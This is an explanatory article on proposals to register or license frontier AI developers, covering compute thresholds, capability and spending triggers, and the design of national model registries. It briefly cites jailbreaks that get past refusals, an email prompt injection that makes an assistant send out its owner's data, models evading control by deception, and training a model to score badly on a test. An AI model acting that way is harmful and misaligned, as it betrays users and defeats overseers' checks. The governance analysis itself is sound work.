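# Proposals for Licensing and Registering Frontier AI Developers

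## What registration and licensing of AI developers mean

Registration and licensing are two ways for a government to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI models. Under registration, a developer must give the government specified information about itself or a model, but does not need approval. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it does certain things, and the government can revoke that permission. Since 2023, scholars, think tanks and some heads of AI companies have proposed one or both, mostly for the United States and mostly for a handful of firms.

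### Frontier models and training compute

The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability that might pose severe risks to public safety. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies, limits the term to foundation models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangerous capabilities could, for example, let a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, enable catastrophic cyberattacks, or allow a model to evade human control by deception.

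Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because several of the duties they had in mind apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and because in 2023 they did not think any deployed model had yet reached the danger threshold. Their definition also excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. For example, researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for maximally toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such a system to more targeted law, because its builder intends the harm or at least foresees it.

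Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modeled on aircraft certification, uses a looser definition that covers any generally capable model near the state of the art. Under this definition, the regulator doesn't have to judge at the outset whether a model is dangerous. Some of the white paper's co-authors preferred a similar definition, and the white paper describes its own wording as too imprecise for a statute.

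A compute threshold places legal duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Officials can estimate it in advance. Developers plan it carefully for technical and financial reasons, so both officials and developers can tell before a training run whether it will pass the threshold. Compute is also expensive, so a developer who passes the threshold can probably afford to comply. A capability threshold bases duties on what a model can do, which nobody can measure until there is a model to test.

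### Why the proposals single out a few developers

Much AI regulation applies to specific uses of AI, such as in law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would miss part of the danger from frontier models. They gave three reasons, which they called the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

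Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. As developers add compute and data, a model's average error tends to fall smoothly, but its skill at a particular task can improve quite suddenly. Researchers have seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Critics reply that the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the curve becomes smooth when answers are graded by how close they come. Anderljung and colleagues answered that exact success is often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which smooth measure would predict it. Their case does not really depend on this dispute, because abilities also grow after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improves its answers, and a model can do more with a calculator or a search engine than without one. No developer can test a general-purpose model on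 every task it might be good at.

Controlling a model once people have it is hard too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading the inbox send the owner's data elsewhere. Whether a use is harmful often depends on context the developer never sees, since the same copywriting skill can serve an internal newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Developers also cannot design specific safeguards against abilities they have not discovered.

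Once a model is developed, its capabilities spread to other people. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of how capabilities spread. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the trained parameters only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT. An open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, appeared after about two years.

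These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The white paper acknowledges that they are not necessarily typical and that some may be harmless or beneficial, and later research suggests that the Stanford method fails to match the larger model it imitated. Theft matters more for the design of a law, because a thief can take a model before its developer releases it, and a rule that applies only from release would come too late to cover that theft.

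The rules would reach few firms because training a frontier model is expensive. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, their short summary of the white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected a model to require scarce talent and hundreds of millions of dollars or more in compute, so the burden would fall on a handful of well-resourced companies. This economic premise could prove wrong. If millions of people could build such models, the white paper says, regulators might do better to police uses and strengthen defenses. Some of the white paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the summary says it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

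### What a developer may not do until government has acted

Suppose a company plans to start training a large model in March and sell access to it in October. Under plain registration, it files the required information and proceeds without needing approval. If the law requires a license for development, the company cannot start training until the government grants one. If the law requires a license only for deployment, the company can train the model without one but needs it before a wide release. A permit is a license limited to one model, training run, hardware cluster or release.

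Approval regulation sets a stricter standard of proof by barring a company from selling a model, and in some versions from developing it, until a regulator has accepted test evidence that it is safe. Other licenses can use different criteria, such as the development license that Anderljung and colleagues sketched. It could depend on security against theft and how the company assesses risk, which a regulator can evaluate without a finished model.

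A weaker proposal would not make companies wait for approval. The law would set binding safety standards, and a supervisory authority would fine companies that break them. Licensing appeals to people who think that, for some harms, a penalty after the breach comes too late.

Registration and licensing overlap more than their definitions suggest. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a registry that need not impose any other substantive requirements at first, and compared it to the registration of corporations, securities broker-dealers and companies that handle civilian nuclear material. But they would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and would remove developers from the registry for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. The government could therefore stop a model's use because of a bad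 filing, though not because the model was dangerous. They reserved the word "licensing" for regimes with specific requirements, like those for lawyers, insurers and hospitals, and saw registration as the groundwork for such a regime.

A regulator could license a company, a training run or a finished model. A company license could cover many models at once, while a permit for each run or release would require an official to approve every new model before the company trains or releases it.

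### The regimes the authors borrow from

The drug precedent began in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the law gave the agency only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug and no power to check whether a drug worked. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and introduced clinical trials for safety and effectiveness. Today a company studies dosing and toxicity, runs several phases of trials on thousands of patients and submits all the results. A team of FDA experts then has six to ten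 months to decide whether to approve the drug.

Aircraft certification involves the regulator earlier. A manufacturer consults the Federal Aviation Administration about a proposed design, and after a formal application the two work out ground and flight tests on prototypes that would show the design is safe and meets federal rules. Once the agency accepts the results, the manufacturer may build and sell that type of plane. Salvador chose this process as the main model for AI and cited its safety record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control surely contributed to that record too.

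Banking is an example of licensing a firm. Banks in the European Union need a license to operate, and supervisors can revoke it under certain conditions. The license depends on the bank's conduct and does not require anything like a drug trial for each product.

Unlike the rest, the US Federal Select Agent Program governs possession. Most people who possess, use or transfer certain highly dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government and follow rules on handling them. They also undergo inspections and security risk assessments, the latter meant to keep the material away from bad actors. Anderljung and colleagues cited the program, and the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before they fly, as precedents for control at the development stage.

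That comparison is stronger than it first sounds. A trained model on a company's servers is more like a pathogen in a laboratory freezer than a pill in a pharmacy, because someone can steal it and staff may work with it long before any customer does. This use within the company is called internal deployment, and a rule modeled only on drug sales would not cover it.

The comparison with drugs and aircraft is also imperfect because there is no settled list of failures to look for in a general-purpose model. An aircraft inspector knows what a plane is for and roughly how it might fail. Salvador counts writing a specific, comprehensive and testable list for general-purpose models among the five major challenges for an approval scheme.

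### How the debate opened in 2023

On April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny testified before a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. He was president of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. A group of AI experts and industry leaders had just called for a pause in AI development in an open letter. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny thought a verifiable international pause was "close to impossible." He recommended instead that the government use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models above a certain size.

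That amounts to registration, though it isn't called that. At the same hearing he went further, saying "I think we need a licensing regime," according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Anderljung and colleagues quote his longer remark, in which he called for rules to stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, and for guarantees of security before deployment.

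Licensing reached a much larger audience on May 16, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the official record (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He proposed a US or global agency that could "take that license away" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, remarked that it was odd to hear large companies plead for regulation.

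Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and thought the country probably needed a Cabinet-level body for AI. The Associated Press (2023) reported that he compared his proposed regulator to the FDA. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin and three other senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, as supporters of a federal AI agency.

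Christina Montgomery of IBM rejected the premise of licensing and asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, and none for the technology itself. This is a serious alternative to licensing, and it would place no special burden on anyone just for training a model. But it is weak against the three problems that Anderljung and colleagues described two months later. A rule about AI in hiring or hospitals will not stop a criminal who runs a stolen copy of a model, and it gives no one a reason to look for dangerous abilities before a model is released.

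Hadfield and colleagues also published their registry proposal in July. Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop applied the FDA's model to foundation models in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), which Salvador cites. They wrote the discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain.

| Author | Year | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny (testimony) | 2023 | License, with mandatory reporting |
| Altman (testimony) | 2023 | License |
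| Anderljung and colleagues | 2023 | Tiered regime with registration and a possible license |
| Hadfield and colleagues | 2023 | Registry |
| Stein and Dunlop | 2023 | Approval scheme |
| Salvador, *Certified Safe* | 2024 | Approval scheme |

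## Which models and developers would be covered

A law that requires AI developers to register or hold a license must define which developers it covers. Drafters have used three kinds of criteria: the amount of compute used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and the developer's size or spending. A company can meet one criterion but not another. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine which of them have heavier duties.

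### Estimating training compute

A common rule of thumb for language models is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from counting operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

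Suppose Model A has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Model B has 400 billion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Model B has four times the parameters and five times the data, so it needs twenty times the compute.

| Threshold | Model A (6 × 10^24) | Model B (1.2 × 10^26) |
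|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Above | Above |
| 10^25 FLOP | Below | Above |
| 10^26 FLOP | Below | Above |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26, and California uses the same number. The US Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese AI companies sets lower thresholds of 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data and 10^23 for a duty to notify the department of certain deals. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, note in *Beyond FLOPs* that European and American regulators chose different numbers without explaining either.

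Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters that a token passes through count toward N in the formula. If Model B used a tenth of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest defense of compute thresholds. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, makes much the same case. Both start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls steadily as developers add compute. Lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability can bring more danger, so a regulator can use compute as a rough guide to which models may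 need scrutiny.

Officials can know how much computing power a model's training will use before it starts, so a law could require the developer to secure its systems against theft by then. Outsiders can also verify the figure afterwards without seeing the model's design or data, because cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour.

Compute is also fairly hard to game. With a given algorithm, training on less compute produces a weaker model, so a developer who stays below the threshold gives up capability. A developer can lower a benchmark score while giving up much less, by training the model to do badly on that test. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that firms might stop training just below the threshold and release more error-prone models as a result. That could happen near the threshold, but a company racing to build the most capable model has little reason to do it.

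The higher a compute threshold is set, the fewer small developers can afford to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimated that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they called rather optimistic, and left out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. At that rental price, Model A costs about $4 million, which many startups could afford, and Model B costs about $84 million, which few could.

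By one account, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU in July 2024 with officially reported training compute above 10^25 operations. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2.5 and perhaps a handful of others above that threshold. No developer had officially reported a model at 10^26. Lower thresholds would cover far more models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts two models above 10^23 in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written. All these counts are dated, because the compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months.

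Heim and Koessler want the compute threshold to act as a first filter that picks out models for reporting and testing, since they don't think compute measures danger. The test results would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already takes a similar approach to online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they create. The general principle is that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. Precautions such as strong security can also start at the compute threshold, provided the developer can drop them once it shows they are unnecessary.

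Crossing a compute threshold is a decent reason to make a company register and tell the government what it is building, but a much weaker reason to deny it a license. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King nevertheless proposed a framework in which developers above a compute threshold would have to give notice of development, have the model evaluated and get a license before deploying it.

Compute thresholds can be set at different levels. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier of mid-2024 between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above the frontier, like Biden's, covers only the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody has seen yet. The European threshold also covered the current generation. An even lower threshold leaves a margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

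### What a compute threshold misses

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her critique lacked nuance about what such thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. They conceded much of her premise, agreeing that compute correlates only loosely with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk. But they expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

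Later events have mostly supported Hooker on obsolescence, partly because algorithms have kept improving. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held, another developer could match Model B with less than 10^26 FLOP within three months, and with less than 10^25 in about 32 months, but the threshold would still cover only Model B.

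A single invention can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. A sixfold reduction in D would lower Model B's training compute to 2 × 10^25, though the reduction may not hold at that scale. They also describe distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and gets strong capabilities with a fraction of the compute. California's definition of a frontier model doesn't address distillation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in the version they describe, also covers models distilled from a covered model.

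The most difficult case for compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before it answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, bases much of its argument on o1. It describes the model as significantly better than any other frontier model, especially in mathematics and coding, though OpenAI had not simply trained a much larger model. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those two areas, but it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill with a 10^26 threshold that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month. Newsom raised a related objection in his veto message, that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so.

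Reasoning models also perform better when they use more compute on each answer. C = 6ND omits this compute because it is used after training, each time somebody runs the model. Two customers can get quite different performance from the same copy of Model A, depending on how much they are willing to spend on each answer. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a threshold applied to each model separately will cover none of them.

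Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, found that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5. A company's newer flagship model therefore does not necessarily take more compute to train than an older one.

Compute thresholds must also specify which compute counts. After pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, developers refine the model with further training. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding the compute used for this later training, partly because it usually came to around 1% of pretraining compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that it had reached 10% to 20% of total compute and would probably keep rising. The AI Act counts it, along with the compute used to generate artificial training data.

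Counting later training would not yet change whether Model A is covered. If later training took 20 percent of the total compute, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24, still under the European threshold. Later training would have to use 4 × 10^24, two-thirds as much as pretraining, for the model to cross it. The method of counting matters only for models near a threshold, although that group grows as later training takes up a larger share of compute.

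Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder questions. When a training run fails and restarts from a saved point, a law must say whether to count the repeated computation twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training compute keeps growing. And if a covered model discovers a far more efficient design, and the developer trains a small model with that design, it is unclear whether the small model should be covered. Regulators could settle any of these questions, but American states might settle them differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

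Ball and Ramakrishnan expect thresholds to cover too many models as well as miss some. The most powerful models of the next few years will probably pass any threshold set today, but so will many that are no longer near the frontier. A regulator with few technical staff would then spend its time on those older models.

### Measured capability as a trigger

A capability threshold would avoid the guesswork of a compute threshold by specifying the dangerous ability itself, such as giving substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would also cover dangerous models trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach. It classifies a model as posing systemic risk if the model has "high-impact capabilities," meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that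 a model has them. The developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

A license to begin training cannot depend on measured capability, because a model cannot be tested before it exists. Forecasts of a model's capabilities are still unreliable, and tests can miss abilities that a model has.

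Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if regulation begins when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look. This seems right for a law with no other trigger, and the problem is particularly serious because governments depend on the companies for most of what they know about these models. The objection is much weaker if the law applies a compute threshold first, because a developer that crosses the threshold has to run the tests and can't stay outside the law by not looking.

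Models built for biology pose problems for both approaches. Heim and Koessler report that specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A threshold that low can cover many developers, and a regulator would have to verify how much of the training data was biological. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for these models at all.

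### Keeping the threshold current

Any fixed compute threshold will go out of date, but it isn't obvious whether it should rise or fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because less compute now produces the same ability. But they also allow more companies and universities to train models above the threshold, and raising it would limit the burden on them and on the regulator. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it too, since they also let more developers cross it, though they don't make a model of a given size any more dangerous. The threshold may also rise if models trained with 10^26 operations turn out to be safe, or if society gets better at defending itself, because there would be less reason to watch such models.

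The simplest solution is to require regular reviews of the threshold. The California act requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold. Heim and Koessler wanted officials to review Biden's threshold at least every couple of months. Most agencies take much longer than that to write rules, but Congress could authorize an agency to change the threshold first and take public comments afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey that found federal agencies review their rules more often when the law sets a clear interval.

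Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler mention tying it to the model with the most training compute, or setting it one order of magnitude below that model. Suppose the largest deployed model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the law sets the threshold at a tenth of that. Model B, at 1.2 × 10^26, is covered. A year later a competitor deploys a model that took 2 × 10^27, which raises the threshold to 2 × 10^26. Model B is no longer covered, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

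That result makes no sense if the threshold is meant to track danger, since an old ability can do as much harm when it spreads as when it first appears. But the threshold can instead mark where the government lacks information. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) defends the registry that she, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023, with an initial threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose that threshold because the government could not see what developers were building beyond it, and they did not claim that danger began there. On this view, Model B can drop out once officials understand models like it.

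Hadfield expects the threshold to change but gives no rule for changing it. She accepts that smaller models may turn out to need regulation, and thinks the registry would help the government find that out. Her argument is less vulnerable to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, but o1 is still a problem for it, because unfamiliar abilities can now appear in a model trained without a record amount of compute. A threshold that moves with the largest model also requires officials to know how much compute that model took. Developers often keep that figure secret, so the threshold can't work without some reporting requirement.

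Researchers have also suggested adjusting a model's compute count for progress in algorithms, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute," and a model trained with better methods would get a higher count for the same number of operations. But someone has to choose the performance test that defines "better," and there is no agreed test. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute for their own safety policies but advise regulators against it for now.

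A threshold set in dollars also rises over time when measured in compute. As amended, SB 1047 covered a model only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The RAISE Act, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, has the same two conditions. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost condition is stricter, because $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Model B would cost $84 million, so it would not be covered. The compute that a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years, so the effective threshold doubles with it. This protects smaller developers as prices fall, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants the threshold to fall as algorithms improve.

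### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define coverage by company rather than by model. Their sample text covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. They estimate that between five and ten American firms are at the frontier, and these firms change much more slowly than their models do. A company spending threshold also avoids the question of how to count failed training runs.

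Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A developer might guard a secret algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains its own powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Or it might own two models that could be tolerable separately but dangerous together, such as a highly capable autonomous model with no secret knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has that knowledge. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast it with drugs, which usually stay as safe as they were when they left the factory.

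This is a strong argument for company-wide duties but a weaker one for a company-based trigger, because a law can use a model to decide which developers are covered and then regulate everything they do. California partly does this by requiring a developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and has enough revenue to publish a safety framework for the whole company. The better reasons for Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger are that it is simple and would have covered o1-mini, which came from a big developer.

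Revenue and spending thresholds cover different firms. The California act's heavier duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. A new laboratory that had raised several billion dollars, spent $2 billion a year on research and had nothing to sell yet could train Model B and avoid those duties. A spending trigger would cover it from the year in which it planned to spend the money. For a law about the risks of development, spending is the better measure. Revenue is a better guide to how many customers a company has and whether it can afford to comply.

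Any trigger based on size has trouble covering a small firm with a dangerous model. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year, takes in $10 million, and distills a larger model into one the size of Model A that gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The firm is well below the thresholds of $1 billion in spending and $500 million in revenue, and its training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is below both the Californian and the European compute thresholds. New York's provision on distillation might cover the model, but only if the larger model met the law's conditions. The European Commission could designate the smaller model, but it would first have to learn that the model warranted designation.

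Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want their trigger to be the only form of AI regulation, and they allow that a law might one day refer to dangerous properties directly, if models clearly show them. The case for starting with large developers is that they will usually reach a dangerous ability first, which gives everyone else some warning. The length of that warning depends on how quickly other developers catch up. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, an ability that first needed Model B's compute will need only Model A's a little over three years later, and distillation could shorten the wait considerably. California's legislature left this gap open, but it acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

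## National registries of large AI models

The least a law can require of the developers it covers is information. In July 2023, Hadfield and colleagues pointed out that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Each company knew what it was building and which safety tests it was running, but could only guess what its competitors were doing. They proposed a national registry of large models. A much more detailed design followed in 2024, written by four people, three of whom were new to the idea. New York has since passed a law that requires registration starting on January 1, 2027.

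### The 2023 proposal

A developer whose model was slightly beyond GPT-4 would confidentially describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry. The developer would keep the model and the data files. This would make filing easy, and a hacker who broke into the registry could not steal the model there, but officials would also have no model to test.

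Hadfield and colleagues wanted a secure office in an existing department to run the registry at first. They suggested the Department of Commerce, which handles technology standards and export controls; the Department of Energy, which advises on the safety of technology the government buys; or the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for critical infrastructure. They thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow some progress without new legislation.

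They also expected the registry to help identify suspect companies. Most companies that mean no harm would comply, so anyone who evaded such a simple duty would merit a closer look from law enforcement. This works only if officials can find out about unregistered models some other way. Customers could help, because the proposal would also ban the use of unregistered models, and buyers could ask developers for proof of registration. But that wouldn't help officials find a group that trains a model for its own use, since it has no customers.

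Hadfield and colleagues' other argument was about democracy. They argued that decisions about how fast these models reach the public, and what tests should come first, affect everyone, so executives with a legal duty to shareholders should not be the only people with the information to make those decisions.

### What a developer would file

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a proposal nearly as specific as a registration form. Hadfield is one of the four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the report. A developer would have to register a qualifying model before giving the public access to it. A model would qualify if it exceeded any one of several thresholds, which cover compute, training data, active parameters and dangerous fields such as biological weapons.

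Take Model B again, with its 400 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens of training data and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It falls below the report's example thresholds of 10^14 tokens and 10^12 active parameters but above the one of 10^26 FLOP, so its developer must register it. Suppose the developer used another 10^25 FLOP to refine the model and wants to release it on April 1. Its entry might look like this:

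| Field | What the developer of Model B files | What officials can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, tax number, address, emergency contact, release date | Find the responsible company quickly |
| Openness | Weights, training data and source code all closed | Tell whether the developer can still withdraw the model |
| Size | 400 billion parameters, all active | Make a rough guess at capability |
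| Compute | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, including later training | Make a better guess, and apply compute thresholds |
| Training data | 50 trillion tokens; boxes ticked for text and images | Spot models trained on biological or chemical data |
| Architecture | Type of network, number and types of layers, notable innovations | Interpret the figures for size and compute |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, name of the cloud provider | Follow the growth of computing power |
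| Security | How the company protects weights, data and source code | Compare practices and develop standards |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of the tests it ran | Learn about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Functions | A few plain sentences, other known uses, links to manuals | See where people are likely to use the model |
| Monitoring | What the company tracks after release and what triggers a response | Check that someone is watching for incidents |

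The form's figures for parameters and compute must be accurate to within 10%, and the number of tokens to within 5%.

McKernon and colleagues wanted the registry to collect mostly information that developers already have, and nothing without a clear purpose. They decided not to ask where the training data came from or whether it was under copyright. Developers treat their data as a competitive advantage, and disclosing details about it can expose them to lawsuits, so requiring those details might have delayed the whole registry. They wanted the description of a model's architecture to be detailed enough for an expert to distinguish the model from similar ones, but not to copy it. They concede that regulators would find such descriptions hard to verify and that developers might keep them vague.

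In the registry's evaluations field, developers would have to report the results of any tests they ran, but they would not have to run any particular test, because McKernon and colleagues thought the science of testing was too young. A company that tested its model thoroughly might therefore file a more worrying entry than a careless competitor that ran few tests. McKernon and colleagues would make tests mandatory once good ones exist, which would remove most of this problem.

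### Model families and updates

Developers rarely release just one version of a model. GPT-3 was originally eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and by 2024 at least fifty models shared the name. Requiring a full filing for each would waste time. McKernon and colleagues suggest following the FDA, which lets a company register medications together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in strength. A developer could likewise group similar models into a family, and the entry would describe the most capable member.

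Suppose Model B's developer releases a smaller, cheaper version in June. It would only have to give the registry the new version's name. The same would apply in September if it released a version with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, because the total of 1.5 × 10^26 is about 15% more than the registered figure, and the report suggests a full new entry only at 20%. A version with 500 billion parameters the next February would need a full entry because it would be 25% larger than the original. The developer would also have to confirm or correct its information twice a year, and start a new family for any version released more than two years after the first registration.

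A company could try to put all its models into one family to save paperwork. To discourage this, every member of a family would have to meet the same security requirements and be equally open, and any future rule that applied to one member would apply to all. If the developer published the weights of its small June version, for example, that version would need its own family.

The September version is harder to deal with. OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason can greatly improve it, and such training may well add less than 20% to the model's compute. McKernon and colleagues would also require a full entry if a version's score on a test of a dangerous ability rose by a set amount or crossed a set level, such as 80% on a test of whether it can copy itself to other machines and keep running. But they acknowledged that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist. Without them,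 officials might learn only the name of a version whose abilities had changed a lot.

The report's choice to wait until public release has a similar drawback, because a company could use Model B internally for months before April 1 without telling anyone in government. American drug companies must register before clinical trials, pesticide makers before manufacturing, and nuclear operators from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues chose a later point for AI because early figures would be unreliable and many models never reach the public. They admitted that a model could cause harm before release, through theft or a loss of control during testing, and thought governments should eventually have insight into models during development.

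### What officials could do with the entries

The most basic use of a registry is to identify who is accountable for a model. Similarly, when a corporation registers, it names an agent who can accept legal papers so that the company can be sued. If criminals used a registered model in a cyberattack, officials would know which company to contact and whether it could still shut off access. They could also check whether the company had broken existing laws, such as those on export controls or biological weapons.

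A registry also makes later laws easier to write and apply. If Congress wanted stricter security for models trained on biological data, an agency could use the registry to count those models before the vote and contact their developers immediately afterward. McKernon and colleagues wanted the government to run the registry itself so that its staff would learn about the technology. They were wary of outsourcing, citing the reliance on private credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis and the problems with Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

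A registry can't stop a release. A developer that files a complete and truthful entry has done its duty and can release its model, even if the entry reports that the model gave novices real help with a dangerous pathogen. An official could urge the developer to wait, or could look for another law that applies.

McKernon and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately. They argued that licensing and mandatory standards work in mature industries, where people understand the risks and how to reduce them. In 2024, AI safety tests and security practices were still immature, and enforcing them would have slowed releases without anyone knowing whether the rules helped. They insisted that the registry was not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But the uses they listed for it include licensing, audits and mandatory off switches, so a company could reasonably doubt that assurance.

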